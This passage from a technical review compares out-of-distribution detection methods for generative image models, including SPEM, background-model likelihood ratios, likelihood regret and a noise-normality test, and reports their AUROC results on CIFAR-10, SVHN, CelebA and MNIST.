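The theorem gives a lower limit on how much the model's average log-likelihood for in-distribution images exceeds its average for OOD images. In the simplest form, with noise added only to the OOD images, this limit is the entropy of the noisy OOD images minus the model's average negative log-likelihood on the in-distribution images. Stronger noise raises the limit. The theorem doesn't guarantee a particular AUROC, and the limit leaves out how badly the model fits the OOD images, which nobody can calculate in advance. The version for SPEM also assumes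 that the amount of noise is independent of the image, although in SPEM it depends on the image.

Unlike the compression score, SPEM works with either CIFAR-10 or SVHN as the in-distribution data. With ResFlow, it raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.026 to 0.992, and for CIFAR-10 against CelebA from 0.635 to 0.983. It also reached at least 0.999 on all three pairs with SVHN as the in-distribution data.

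Most of this success comes from the memory bank. The similarity $\lambda$ alone, without any generative model, matched or beat SPEM on nine of the ten pairs of datasets, and Kim and Yoon don't claim that SPEM is better. A variant that discards the image and gives the flow only the noise scored 0.994 on SVHN. This is to be expected, though they describe it as striking, because stronger noise has a lower likelihood. The flow is only measuring how much noise the program added, which is an indirect way of measuring $\lambda$.

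To test what the flow contributes, they replaced the real similarities with random numbers that separated the two datasets only moderately, with an AUROC of about 0.76. With SVHN as the in-distribution data, SPEM then scored between 0.785 and 0.819. This is better than the random similarities but much worse than the flow's likelihood, which had scored at least 0.995 on the same pairs without any added noise.

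SPEM is therefore more useful as evidence for the claim that entropy controls likelihood than as a substitute for stand-ins. ResNet-152 learned its features from labelled photographs of 1,000 kinds of objects. Using the similarity directly requires a suitable pretrained network, which a designer working with medical scans or industrial parts may not have.

### Other ways to do without damaged images

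A background model can learn from real images instead of perturbed ones. In 2020, Robin Schirrmeister and colleagues trained one flow on the in-distribution data and another on a much broader collection of natural images, then used the ratio of their likelihoods as the out-of-distribution score. The broad model learns the local regularities that most photographs share, such as smooth surfaces, so the effect of these regularities should largely cancel in the ratio. This model is a more natural comparison than a file compressor, which isn't trained on photographs, but it requires the large external dataset that perturbed images were meant to replace.

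Xiao and colleagues get their second model from the test image itself. Their score, likelihood regret, measures how much a VAE's lower bound on the log-likelihood improves when the program adjusts the encoder for this one image:

$$\mathrm{LR}(x) = \mathcal{L}(x;\ \text{adjusted encoder}) - \mathcal{L}(x;\ \text{original encoder}).$$

For a familiar image, the original encoder is already close to the best choice, so the improvement is small. A larger improvement suggests that the image is out-of-distribution. Both terms of the score come from the same image, so the image's complexity affects both.

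Likelihood regret worked on images much simpler and much more complex than the training data. With a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.875 on SVHN, 0.974 on constant images and 0.994 on noise. It was weaker on CelebA (0.714) and LSUN (0.691). The decoder has to stay fixed, because a VAE can adapt to any image when the encoder as well as the decoder is adjusted. Adjusting both reduced the AUROC on SVHN to 0.195. Each image requires 100 training steps, which took less than 0.3 seconds.

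ROSE, the score from Choi, Yoon and colleagues' 2021 comparison, also uses a likelihood-ratio statistic from a single trained model, but doesn't retrain the model for each image. It was the most reliable detector in the brightness tests on faces, but not in those on SVHN.

Mu Cai and Yixuan Li introduced frequency-regularised models in 2022. These generative models are trained with added information about each image's high frequencies, so that smooth backgrounds have less influence on the likelihood. This emphasises the detail that a Gaussian blur would remove. The approach applies to VAEs, Glow and PixelCNN++ and needs no second model.

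*The Signal in the Noise* abandons likelihood completely. A continuous flow learns to turn Gaussian noise into training images, and running it backwards turns an image into noise. If the image is in-distribution, the resulting 3,072 numbers should look like independent draws from a standard bell curve. The method checks two consequences of this:

- The Anderson–Darling test measures how far the numbers, taken together, depart from a bell curve.
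- A frequency analysis looks for patterns among them. In pure noise, the standard deviation of the strengths of the different frequencies equals their mean, so the ratio of the two is 1. Regular patterns make some frequencies much stronger and raise the ratio.

The program converts each check's result into a percentile among held-out in-distribution images and uses the higher percentile as the score. An image at the 60th percentile on the first check and the 99th on the second gets 0.99. In-distribution images have two chances of a high score, so a threshold of 0.95 would wrongly flag nearly 10% of them if the checks were independent. The method corrects for this with a second set of held-out images.

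With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, the AUROC was 0.946 on SVHN and 0.671 on CelebA. With CelebA, it was 0.986 on SVHN and 0.910 on CIFAR-10. Simple images still cause some errors, but these are now false alarms. CIFAR-10 photographs with a large, evenly coloured background leave a visible patch in the noise, and some get the highest OOD scores.

### Whether complexity explains both noise and blur

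Both noise and blur can produce useful stand-ins, which seems odd because noise makes images harder to predict and blur makes them easier. As expected, the two have opposite effects on the likelihood. *The Signal in the Noise* reports that, for a flow trained on CIFAR-10, detection by likelihood had an AUROC of 1.00 on photographs damaged by Gaussian noise and 0.20 on those damaged by Gaussian blur.

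The stand-ins serve different purposes, which explains most of the contradiction. A detector trained to reject damaged images needs examples it gets wrong. Blurring provides them and noise doesn't, which is consistent with RND's results on SVHN.

A likelihood ratio uses the noisy images to train a second model whose likelihood also depends strongly on complexity, so much of this dependence cancels even if the images don't resemble OOD data. Lu and colleagues' retraining experiments make it plausible that the second model shares this dependence, since Glow and PixelCNN++ ranked images by simplicity even after training on an unusual tenth of the data. The two models must still differ in some useful way, and they do because training on noise makes the second model penalize unlikely pixel values less.

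But complexity doesn't explain which perturbation works in the likelihood ratio. With VAEs trained on CIFAR-10, a background model trained on blurred images detected SVHN, and one trained on noisy images didn't. If low complexity were the reason, blurring should have worked even better on MNIST, which is simpler than SVHN by every measure of file size. Gaussian blur failed on MNIST, and random replacement worked.

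An image's compressed size can differ from what its frequency content would suggest. MNIST digits make small files but have sharp edges, whereas SVHN images make small files and are smooth. File size therefore predicts the errors of the plain likelihood, while a blurred background model seems to respond to smoothness.

An experiment could separate the effects of low complexity and smoothness by simplifying photographs without blurring them, for example by reducing each colour channel to four brightness levels. This shrinks the files but leaves sharp edges. If low complexity makes a stand-in useful, a detector trained with these images should reject house numbers about as well as one trained with blurred copies of the same file size. If smoothness matters instead, only training with the blurred copies should work.
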